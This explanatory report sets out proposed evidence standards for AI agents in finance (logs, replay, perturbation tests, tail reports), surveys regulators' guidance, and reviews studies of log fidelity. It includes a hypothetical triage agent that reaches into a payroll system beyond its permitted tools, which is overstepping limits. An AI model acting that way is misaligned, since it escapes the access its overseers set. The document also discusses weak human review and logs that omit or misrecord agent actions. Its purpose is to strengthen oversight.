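# Minimum evidence standards for using agentic AI in finance: logs, replay, perturbation testing and tail reporting

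## What does a financial firm need to know before it relies on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. Banks, insurers, brokers and asset managers now give agents work that their staff used to do, such as sorting alerts about suspicious payments, assembling the file on a company that wants a loan, or suggesting trades. These firms have decades of experience checking statistical models before relying on them, but many of their methods do not carry over to agents. One proposal would have a firm collect four kinds of evidence before it relies on an agent's work: logs of what the agent did, replays of past cases, tests that change the agent's inputs, and a report on rare but severe failures.

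### How an agent works

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same passage can lead to different continuations. On its own, the model produces only text, so it cannot open a customer's file or search a list of sanctioned people.

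The harness, the ordinary software around the model, supplies that missing part. It sends prompts, runs tools, reads the answer and enforces limits. When a task needs outside information, the model outputs a request in an agreed format, naming a tool and the arguments to pass to it. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that goes back into the model. A tool call is one such request, with its arguments and result. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of calls.

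In an invented example, a bank's monitoring software raises 60,000 alerts a year about customers' transactions, and an agent handles each alert before any person does. The agent has three tools: a customer profile, a risk score from an older statistical model, and a sanctions check, which compares a name with official lists of people and companies that the bank may not serve. It returns one of three answers. "Dismiss" closes the alert, "investigate" sends it to an analyst, and "escalate" sends it to a senior compliance officer. The bank has decided in advance to count one error, dismissing a true sanctions match, as a severe failure, meaning one whose consequence exceeds a limit the bank has set.

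Suppose an alert concerns a customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list. The model first requests the sanctions check, which returns a possible match and a date of birth. It then requests the customer profile, which has a different date of birth, and the risk score, which is low. The agent returns "dismiss", and it may well be right. But the bank would receive the same answer if the model had left a middle name out of its query, if the profile had the day and month reversed, or if the sanctions tool had timed out and the model had treated the empty result as no match.

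### Why the usual model checks fall short

A credit-scoring model estimates an applicant's probability of default by weighting and combining a fixed list of facts, such as income, debts and missed payments. The same facts always produce the same score unless the bank changes the model. If the bank built the model, it holds the weights, so its validators (staff who test models independently of the people who build them) can recompute any past score and see which facts raised or lowered it.

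An agent acts in steps, and a mistake at one step can carry into the next. Julia Leung, who heads Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), gave this compounding of errors as one reason for new guidance, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). If the three tool calls and the final judgement in the alert example were each right 98% of the time, independently of one another, and any one mistake spoiled the result, only about 92% of runs would be right. Real steps are not independent, and a later one sometimes repairs an earlier one, so a firm cannot work out how reliable the whole run is from the reliability of each step.

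An agent can also label the same alert "dismiss" on Monday and "investigate" on Tuesday, even if nothing in the file has changed. One correct answer from an agent is therefore weaker evidence than one correct credit score, because the score will be the same next time, while the agent's answer may be different.

A firm that rents its model from an outside vendor may have little control over when the model changes, and updates often come at short notice, according to members of an industry group that advises the UK's central bank (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Many firms also rent from the same few companies, so one update can reach a good part of the industry at once. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest suppliers of access to models accounted for 54% of the relationships that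 UK firms reported.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) tie their evidence to a deployment rather than a product. A deployment includes the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the agent's access rights, the environment it runs in, the person accountable for it and when that configuration was in force. The same product poses a different risk with read-only access in a test environment than with access to live systems. New tools or a model update can invalidate the firm's earlier evidence.

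That view doesn't fit well with current practice. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 81% of firms in the UK survey relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms for the outside systems they considered most important. A vendor can vouch for its model but not for what a particular bank's harness and tools do with the model's output.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with regulated firms in late 2025. Several participants argued that the existing approach to validation would have to change as agents spread. That approach focuses on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they found less and less workable for complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These are opinions, but they come from the kind of firms that would have to do the validating.

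### When advice becomes the decision

Most of the work at issue is decision-adjacent, meaning its output feeds a financial decision even when a person or another system formally makes that decision. Examples include triaging alerts, reading market research to propose trades that a portfolio manager then approves or rejects, and preparing credit files. Hsu and colleagues cite the Singaporean bank DBS, where agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees.

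A firm still needs evidence about an agent when a person has the last word on its recommendations. People who have seen a long run of sensible recommendations tend to approve the next one without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If reviewers approve everything, the agent is making the decisions, even if the procedure manual assigns them to a person. Under Hsu and colleagues' tests, a firm's claim that an agent operates at a given level of autonomy fails if the approval records show "reflexive acceptance".

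The number of alerts also makes it hard for staff to check every one. Spread over 250 working days, 60,000 alerts come to 240 a day. A proper second look at five minutes each would take 20 hours of staff time a day, which the bank presumably brought in the agent to avoid. Leung called human review of every intermediate step unrealistic.

In triage, the agent's answer also determines which alerts people see, a problem that more diligent reviewers would not fix. Analysts open the alerts marked "investigate" and can correct any needless ones. Nobody opens the alerts marked "dismiss" unless the bank samples them, so reviewers would not see a sanctions match that the agent had wrongly dismissed.

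### How widely financial firms use agents

The most detailed official count for 2026 is the survey mentioned above, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank ran it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. It drew 196 responses, and 105 firms answered the full set of questions, including those about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

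| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row, and 2% of the 105 firms is about two. The most common agents were coding and general productivity tools. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Agents in UK finance therefore mostly advise, so the weakness of human review is already a concern.

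Legal 500 cautions that the 80% describes only the firms that answered, not the whole sector, and figures from elsewhere are lower. The SFC surveyed 20 large firms in Hong Kong in July and August 2026 and found 30% using agents and another 25% piloting them. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports a wider Hong Kong study in which 13% of institutions had agents in place and 56% planned to introduce them. In US banking, KPMG's second-quarter survey (2026) found that most organisations were still piloting agents. European findings on autonomy are similar to the British ones. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited a survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI full or partial authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

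Some of the spread probably comes from differing definitions of "agentic". *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems that set their own goals, learn as they go and coordinate strategically. The alert-triage agent would hardly qualify. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for the US brokerage regulator FINRA, defines it more loosely, listing agent types from conversational assistants to systems that monitor alerts for market abuse. A survey that leaves the definition to its respondents will count systems that meet either definition.

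### Four questions and the evidence for each

A firm needs to know *what happened*, and it finds out from logs. A log is the retained record of one run of the agent. In the example, it contains the alert as the model received it, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the final answer. If an investigator asks in November why the bank dismissed an alert in March, the bank can use the log to see whether the sanctions check returned "no match" or no result at all. Ruppert lists the difficulty of tracing an agent's multi-step reasoning among the risks for brokerage firms, and a firm without logs has little to trace.

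*Can the firm reconstruct the case, or get the same result again?* The term "replay" covers both abilities. In a recorded replay, staff step through the past execution using the stored model and tool responses, without calling the model again. In a live rerun, they give the agent the same case and the model generates new responses. A recorded replay of the March alert lets the bank examine how the agent reached "dismiss". Twenty live reruns would show whether the agent dismisses that alert consistently or only, say, 12 times in 20.

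*Does the agent respond to the right things?* An agent can give consistent, correct answers for a poor reason. If nearly all alerts are harmless, an agent that leans towards "dismiss" whatever the file contains will usually be right. A perturbation test makes one specified change to a case and checks whether the agent responds as it should. For example, if testers edit the customer's date of birth to match the sanctions list, the answer should move away from "dismiss". Reordering the fields in the profile should not change the answer.

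A tail report shows how bad an agent's failures can get. It gives the frequency and size of severe failures separately from average performance. The name comes from the tail of a statistical distribution, the far end that holds the rare, extreme outcomes. Of the four kinds of evidence, the tail report is the hardest to produce, because severe failures can be tied to rare events. A bank may see only a handful of true sanctions matches in a year, too few to learn much about a failure rate.

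These records make up an evidence pack for one use of one agent. A firm that uses the same agent on credit files needs a separate pack, because the tools, inputs and worst outcome all differ.

Vendors and project teams more often quote average accuracy, but a firm can't answer any of the four questions from that figure alone. Suppose that 30 of the 60,000 alerts are true sanctions matches. An agent that dismissed all 30 and handled everything else correctly would score 99.95%. A second agent that caught all 30 but unnecessarily sent 600 harmless alerts to analysts would score 99%. The bank should plainly prefer the second agent, even though the first has higher accuracy. Hsu and colleagues guard against this problem with minimum guarantees, which they call floors. A deployment that fails a safety floor gets no certificate, however good its average is.

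The figure also doesn't help with the other questions. It doesn't explain the March alert. Two runs over the same 60,000 cases can both score 99% but make their 600 errors on different customers. A score on unaltered past cases can't show whether an agent compares dates of birth or just dismisses alerts by default.

No regulator has adopted these four kinds of evidence as a fixed minimum. Hsu and colleagues, writing in September 2026, knew of no published standard for stating, in a form others could test, what a deployed agent may do, and their own scheme is a working draft. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that US examiners now raise AI in every routine bank examination but have no AI-specific rulebook. The four are best read as a proposed minimum, and how much of each a firm needs depends on how it uses the agent. Fair treatment of customers,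 data protection and resistance to attack all need separate evidence.

The proposal would still require more than many firms now do. According to DIGIT, 94% of the 105 firms in the UK survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

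## What do financial regulators already ask for?

Most of what financial regulators have published about AI agents is non-binding guidance. The binding rules are mostly older and apply whatever technology a firm uses. In the US, for example, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and report them. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warns in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* that a bank can breach the act if its agent mishandles alerts.

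The law generally covers results and record-keeping. Regulators address testing an agent and tracking its rare, severe failures mostly in guidance, with one large exception in the European Union.

### The gap in US model guidance

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave US banks guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. These two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, including those they buy from vendors.

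The agencies left generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI out of scope, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

In the alert-triage example, the guidance covers the older statistical model that supplies the customer's risk score, but not the agent that reads the score and dismisses the alert. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing the risk of models that support anti-money-laundering work, so a bank can't use that either.

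Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In the meantime, bankers themselves have to sort out many of the questions about agents, according to an opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

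### What OCC examiners may look for

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence.

The framework creates no new duties. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown notes its permissive wording, in which a bank "may" document one thing or "could" consider another (*The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Crowell & Moring explain that departing from the framework is not in itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to address. But examiners may refer to the framework in coming inspections,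 according to the law firm Jones Day (*OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*, 2026), so banks have a practical reason to read it.

The OCC sorts sixteen components, or areas of review, into six pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may carry out |
| Risk | The consequences if its output or action is unfit for purpose |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions |
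| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work |

Assurance comes closest to an evidence pack. Its components are testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit with independent challenge.

The framework's main principle is that a bank could apply stronger controls to agents that might do more harm, giving less weight to their technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

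The OCC also offers an illustrative way to rank AI uses in four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners can consider: the consequences of the decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance, which includes whether the bank built the system or relies on a third party.

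Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes tiers of AI use. Tier 1, for critical uses, includes real-time credit decisions. Tier 2 includes AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative. Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data.

By these factors, the alert-triage agent would probably belong in one of the top two tiers. It only sorts alerts, but nobody looks at the ones it dismisses, and if it misses a sanctions match, the bank may be unable to reverse the payment.

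#### Records

Banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a summary of the framework in the National Law Review. Another article there, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, advises banks to keep a fuller set of records, including relevant inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. With those records, the bank in the earlier example could explain its March dismissal and check whether anyone had changed the system since.

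This kind of reconstruction corresponds to a recorded replay. It doesn't require a live rerun, so a bank could fully reconstruct the March decision without learning whether the agent would make it again.

Records also matter for the purpose pillar. The OCC suggests that banks state an agent's limits in terms they can test. According to Mayer Brown, a bank may then treat any action outside those limits as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the triage agent finds a way into the bank's payroll system, looks up the customer there and correctly dismisses the alert. If the bank checked only final answers, it would count this as a success. It would discover the problem only from the tool calls in the log.

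#### Testing

Validators have traditionally examined a model before launch and then at intervals. Steptoe reports that the OCC thinks this point-in-time validation may not be enough when outputs vary from run to run, or when a new prompt or a vendor's update changes how the system behaves.

The framework's testing component includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and the use of one language model to grade another's output. The OCC also encourages tests that allow for different behaviour in response to similar prompts, according to another National Law Review article, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*.

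That last suggestion comes close to a perturbation test, but testers would still have to decide beforehand whether a given change should alter the answer. Otherwise, different answers to two similar prompts aren't enough to show an error.

#### Severe failures

The OCC's passage on monitoring is the closest that US banking guidance comes to tail reporting. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it as saying monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". Wrongly dismissing a true sanctions match is one such event. Internal reports may also include incidents and compensation for customers, but the framework does not require banks to estimate how often severe failures occur.

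The OCC suggests that after a failure harms customers, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that it has remedied the harm. The bank needs good logs to do this. For example, if the triage agent had read a timeout as "no match" in March, the bank would need to find every other alert in which the sanctions tool had timed out. If it had stored only the agent's final answers, it would have to review every dismissed alert again.

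The framework is also relevant to the weak human review described earlier. A reviewer may need expertise, information, time and authority to reject what an agent proposes, and a high volume of approvals can weaken the review. Crowell & Moring add that banks may have to provide evidence of the human oversight their risk assessments rely on, and that records of approvals and interventions can help. A bank that placed its agent in a lower tier because a person must approve every action would therefore want figures on how often that person rejects one.

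### Record-keeping duties and US prosecutors

Securities brokers have a firmer duty to keep records. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to preserve specified business records, many for three or six years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two.

Since 2023, brokers have had two options for storing these records electronically. They can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase during the retention period, or a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, complete enough to recreate the original record.

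The SEC wrote the rule without agents in mind. It lists types of record, such as order tickets and business communications, so whether it covers a particular prompt or tool call depends on what the prompt or call contains. An agent's message to a client about a trade is a business communication, but an intermediate query to a research database may not fit any type on the list.

Even where the rule applies, it governs how a broker preserves a record and barely covers capture fidelity, meaning how completely and correctly the log records what ran. A broker could meet the storage requirement by keeping a log in unerasable storage for six years, yet still be unable to explain the agent's decision because the log is missing half the tool results.

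FINRA, the brokerage regulator, is more specific about what a useful log contains. In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, it suggests, but does not require, that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It also says that firms with agents may want to consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions. For testing, it lists privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy as areas to consider, but it does not describe particular tests or discuss separate reports on rare severe failures.

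FINRA's existing rules apply to firms that use AI. Rule 3110, for instance, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. If a firm uses an AI agent to spot suspicious trades by its own staff, the agent becomes part of that system. FINRA could then ask whether relying on the agent was reasonable, and the firm would need some evidence to answer.

Prosecutors may want similar evidence. In a memorandum on 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records reliably show what its AI did and the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memorandum creates no new legal obligation and requires no particular way of keeping records. But it gives companies a reason to keep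 them before any investigation starts.

The memorandum specifically directs prosecutors to consider whether a company can justify zero data retention, an arrangement in which the model's supplier does not store prompts and outputs. A bank may have good privacy reasons for such a contract, because the prompts contain customers' details. But it would then need to keep its own copy of each exchange with the model, since the supplier would have none.

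### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. Its decisions do not bind firms, but national authorities take part in its work and can adopt its views in their own guidance. In June 2026 it published a draft of twelve practices, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and it issued the final version on 15 October.

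The FSB calls the practices a menu and says they are not an international standard. The first four concern governance, such as the role of the board and clear lines of responsibility. Six more cover a single AI use, from its first risk assessment through data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers. Firms are to apply all of them in proportion to their size and what is at stake.

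Only one of the twelve is mainly about performance. It calls on firms to assess, test and keep monitoring each use, in proportion to its importance and risk. A firm could do this with perturbation tests, but it could also use a conventional accuracy test, which would leave most of the questions in the first section unanswered.

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between its June draft and the final version. In the draft, it had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). In the final version, it says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and that more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* attributes the changes to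 feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents and the distinct risks they bring.

In June the FSB suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It dropped that idea from the final text and instead told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The change matters for evidence, although the FSB does not put it in these terms. A manager who watches a new analyst handle 500 alerts well can reasonably infer that the analyst understands the job, because people who get that many right usually do. The same record is weaker evidence that an agent understands the job, because the agent might have dismissed all 500 by default. An employee's skills also tend to change slowly, whereas the final report warns that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools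 or receives new prompts (quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

### Europe and Singapore

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring evidence by law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

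A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Providers must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, though this duty is narrower where other EU law already requires equivalent reports. These reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody has to report how many cases the system handled without incident.

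The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

The duties also cover fewer financial agents than their wording might suggest. An agent that evaluates a person's loan application would normally be high-risk, but one that prepares a credit file on a company would not, because the category concerns individuals. Triaging sanctions alerts is not on the list of high-risk uses, though a mistake there could be far more serious than a wrongly refused loan.

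British regulators have mostly relied on existing rules and expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The PRA expects those banks to keep an inventory of their models, document and test them, have them independently validated and monitor them in use.

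The PRA's definition of a model in SS1/23 is broader than the American one because it includes qualitative outputs. An agent that returns "dismiss" or "escalate" can therefore fall under SS1/23, while the US agencies excluded agents by name. But the PRA wrote SS1/23 before banks had many agents, and firms at the Bank of England's roundtables argued that this kind of validation would have to change.

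The FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, has said it does not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, including firms' duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It published a good-practice paper in October 2026.

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. A firm would list its AI uses, rate the importance of each by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and set controls to match. Those controls include testing, monitoring, human oversight and change management. As in the FSB's practices, the firm would decide what testing is sufficient.

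### No regulator sets a pass mark

The numbers in these texts concern only which firms a text is for and how long firms must keep records. The US model guidance uses a threshold of $30 billion in assets, SEC Rule 17a-4 sets retention periods of three and six years, and the EU's AI Act sets one of six months. None of them sets a maximum rate of severe failures, a minimum level of agreement between repeated runs or a required number of test cases.

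The National Law Review notes that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula for its tiers nor fixed controls for each one. The AI Act requires thresholds but lets providers choose them.

Regulators have good reason not to set a single threshold for all agents. Errors differ so much in their consequences, as the comparison of two triage agents showed, that one figure would be wrong for most of them. But this lets a firm look at its test results first and then choose a threshold that its agent already meets. The AI Act addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to define their thresholds beforehand. US banks have no equivalent obligation for their agents.

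The table compares what the main texts contain on each of the four kinds of evidence. A dash means no specific request.

| Text | Status | Logs | Replay | Perturbation tests | Tail reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Binding on brokers | Preservation of listed records | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Binding; credit scoring from December 2027 | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | – | General testing and robustness | Individual serious incidents only |
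| OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidance | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Resource for examiners | Records of significant actions | Reconstruction, no live rerun | Adversarial tests; similar prompts | Monitoring of rare harmful events |
| FINRA 2026 report | Guidance | Prompts, outputs and model versions | – | General testing | – |
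| FSB's list of twelve practices | Non-binding | General documentation | – | General testing | – |

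## What must a log contain to show what an agent did?

FINRA suggests keeping prompts, outputs and the model version. These records show a bank what went into the agent and what came out, but not what happened in between. To see that, the bank also needs a record of every tool call, including the request, the response and any errors.

### The fields to keep

*Replayable Financial Agents*, by IBM researcher Khatchadourian (2026), sets out most of the log fields a firm needs to examine a run later.

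| Field | What a bank can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Case and run identifiers | Tell three runs of one alert from single runs of three alerts |
| Model and exact version | Find the other alerts that a faulty version handled |
| Full prompt, including the alert | Check whether the model received the fact it missed |
| Settings actually sent to the model | Repeat the run under the same conditions |
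| Tool names, in order | Notice that the agent skipped the sanctions check |
| Arguments | Notice that the query left out a middle name |
| Returned values | Tell bad data from a bad reading of good data |
| Errors | Tell "no match" from a timeout |
| Retries | See the failed attempts behind a successful one |
| Raw answer, and how the harness parsed it | Tell the model's decision from one the harness filled in |
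| Permissions and human approvals | Show what the agent could do and who agreed to what |
| Timestamps | Put events in order and match them to other systems' records |

Arguments and returned values take up a lot of space, but leaving them out of a log can hide differences between runs. A second study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), describes an agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 5 that handled the same faulty data record three times. Each time, it called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the record to a person, so logs of tool names alone would show three identical runs. But in one run it searched the history of past fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing, while in the other two it found a note about 50 earlier cases.

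A log also needs more than one entry per call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that should write at least three for every call it runs: the decision to permit the call, its start, and its completion or failure. If a start has no matching end, an investigator knows that the program stopped midway or the log is incomplete. Refused calls need an entry too, because an agent that keeps requesting payroll data is a concern even if it never gets any.

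### A log for one alert

Here is an invented log for the alert about a customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list.

```
CASE      alert 48213, run 1, 12 March 2026
MODEL     vendor model, version 2026-02-11
PROMPT    triage instructions v9 and alert text (both stored in full)
SETTINGS  temperature: not sent, so vendor default applies
ACCESS    read-only: sanctions_check, customer_profile, risk_score

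09:14:05  CALL 1    sanctions_check(name = "Elena Duarte")
09:14:15  ERROR     call 1: timeout after 10 seconds, no result
09:14:16  RETRY     call 1: same arguments
09:14:17  RESULT 1  possible match, date of birth 03/07/1961
09:14:19  CALL 2    customer_profile(customer = "C-7719")
09:14:20  RESULT 2  "Elena Duarte", date of birth 07/03/1961
09:14:21  CALL 3    risk_score(customer = "C-7719")
09:14:22  RESULT 3  12 out of 100, low
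09:14:26  ANSWER    "The dates of birth differ and the risk score
                    is low. Decision: dismiss."
09:14:26  PARSED    dismiss (read from the answer, no default used)
09:14:27  CLOSED    no human approval (rule: agent may dismiss alone)
```

The agent called all three tools, recovered from a timeout and gave a sensible reason. But the two dates of birth contain the same digits with the first two pairs swapped. If one system writes the day first and the other the month first, the dates are the same, and the bank may have dismissed a true sanctions match. The investigator can't settle this from the log alone, but can see from it that the date formats need checking.

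The investigator can see this only because the bank kept the returned values. Some systems instead store a hash of each value, a short code that changes completely if the value changes at all. Khatchadourian points out that hashes can show that two values differ but not how. Here, two hashes would have confirmed the agent's claim that the dates of birth differ, without showing what the difference was.

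### Does the log match what ran?

All of this assumes that the log is accurate. A firm can't measure a log's capture fidelity (how well it matches what ran) by reading the log alone.

On 6 September 2026, Khatchadourian tested what happens when a log loses entries. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, each worked through eight invented reconciliation cases three times, for a total of 48 executions. In four cases, the agent had to use three tools to look up a ledger value, a statement value and a tolerance. In the other four, the prompt already contained the numbers, so the tools were optional, though both models still used at least one.

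Khatchadourian then made altered copies of the logs, one set without the first tool call and one without any tool calls, and ran several checks on them.

| Check | Missing first call | Missing all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Do repeated runs of a case agree? | 0 of 48 caught | 0 of 48 caught |
| Does the log have a valid format? | 0 of 48 caught | 0 of 48 caught |
| Does the log contain every required tool? | 24 of 48 caught | 24 of 48 caught |
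| Does the log match a second record? | 48 of 48 caught | 48 of 48 caught |

Agreement between runs stayed perfect because all the logs of a case had lost the same entries. A log with no tool calls also passed the format check, since an empty list is valid. The required-tool check worked for the 24 executions in which the agent needed the tools. In the other 24, a log with missing calls looked the same as the log of an agent that hadn't used the tools.

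In the triage example, a bank that requires a sanctions check on every alert would notice if one was missing. If looking up the customer profile is optional, the bank would not notice a missing lookup, even though the profile contained the suspicious date.

The successful check compared the log with a second record. The part of the harness that runs the tools recorded each completed call there before another part wrote the log. The check caught every deletion and raised no false alarms on the 48 unaltered logs.

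However, the same process produced both records. If it had failed to detect a call, or a tool had done something that neither record included, they could have matched and both been wrong. The experiment also can't show how often logs lose entries in practice, because Khatchadourian deleted the entries deliberately.

#### Faults in real logs

Khatchadourian's earlier data contains several unplanned logging faults. In the first, the harness filled in the last label on the task's list whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, and the log didn't mark these defaults. In a task about faulty data records, the default was "quarantine". That was also the most common decision logged for Claude Sonnet 4 in 49 of the 50 cases, and the logs can't show how many of those decisions came from the model rather than the default.

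In the compliance task, the harness defaulted to "investigate" when it could not read the model's answer, which at least sent the alert to a person. A bank whose harness defaulted to "dismiss" would close alerts on which the model had made no decision. In later experiments, Khatchadourian's harness treated unreadable answers as invalid instead of using a default.

The logs for Anthropic's models also recorded the wrong temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. They showed a temperature of zero, but the harness had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the vendor's default. The logs presumably recorded the intended configuration instead of the actual request. Anyone using them to repeat a run would have set the wrong temperature.

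The harness also rewrote the logs of the cases that most needed explaining, those in which the decision changed between runs, and left empty lists in place of the tool outputs.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found a similar problem in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, the harness rejects the request and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the request nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had requested, though all 19 looked complete.

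### A second record from outside the harness

Dai and colleagues found those gaps by keeping a separate record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It records everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with the programs the agent starts and the files it changes. Simple rules then check the harness's log against the ledger for events that the log omits and for entries that may be invented because the ledger has no record of them.

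For the strictest test, the researchers fixed these rules before collecting any logs, then removed, changed or added one item in each of 66 logs. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. Careful reading detected far fewer alterations in an earlier part of the study: 37% for panels of three people deciding by majority vote, and 49% for a language model that seldom raised false alarms.

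These were short programming tasks, and financial agents may produce different errors, but the problem is general. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen software frameworks for building agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

A firm can build such a record from ordinary components. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) route each request to the model through a gateway that records it in full. They did this to plan computing capacity, but the gateway's log would also work as a second record. For the triage agent, the bank could compare the harness's log with the sanctions tool's own query log, ideally with a different team maintaining the query log.

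The model's vendor may also have copies of the model calls, which can be checked against the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved one vendor's copies of 708 calls, and all matched exactly. A bank with a zero-retention contract can't make this check.

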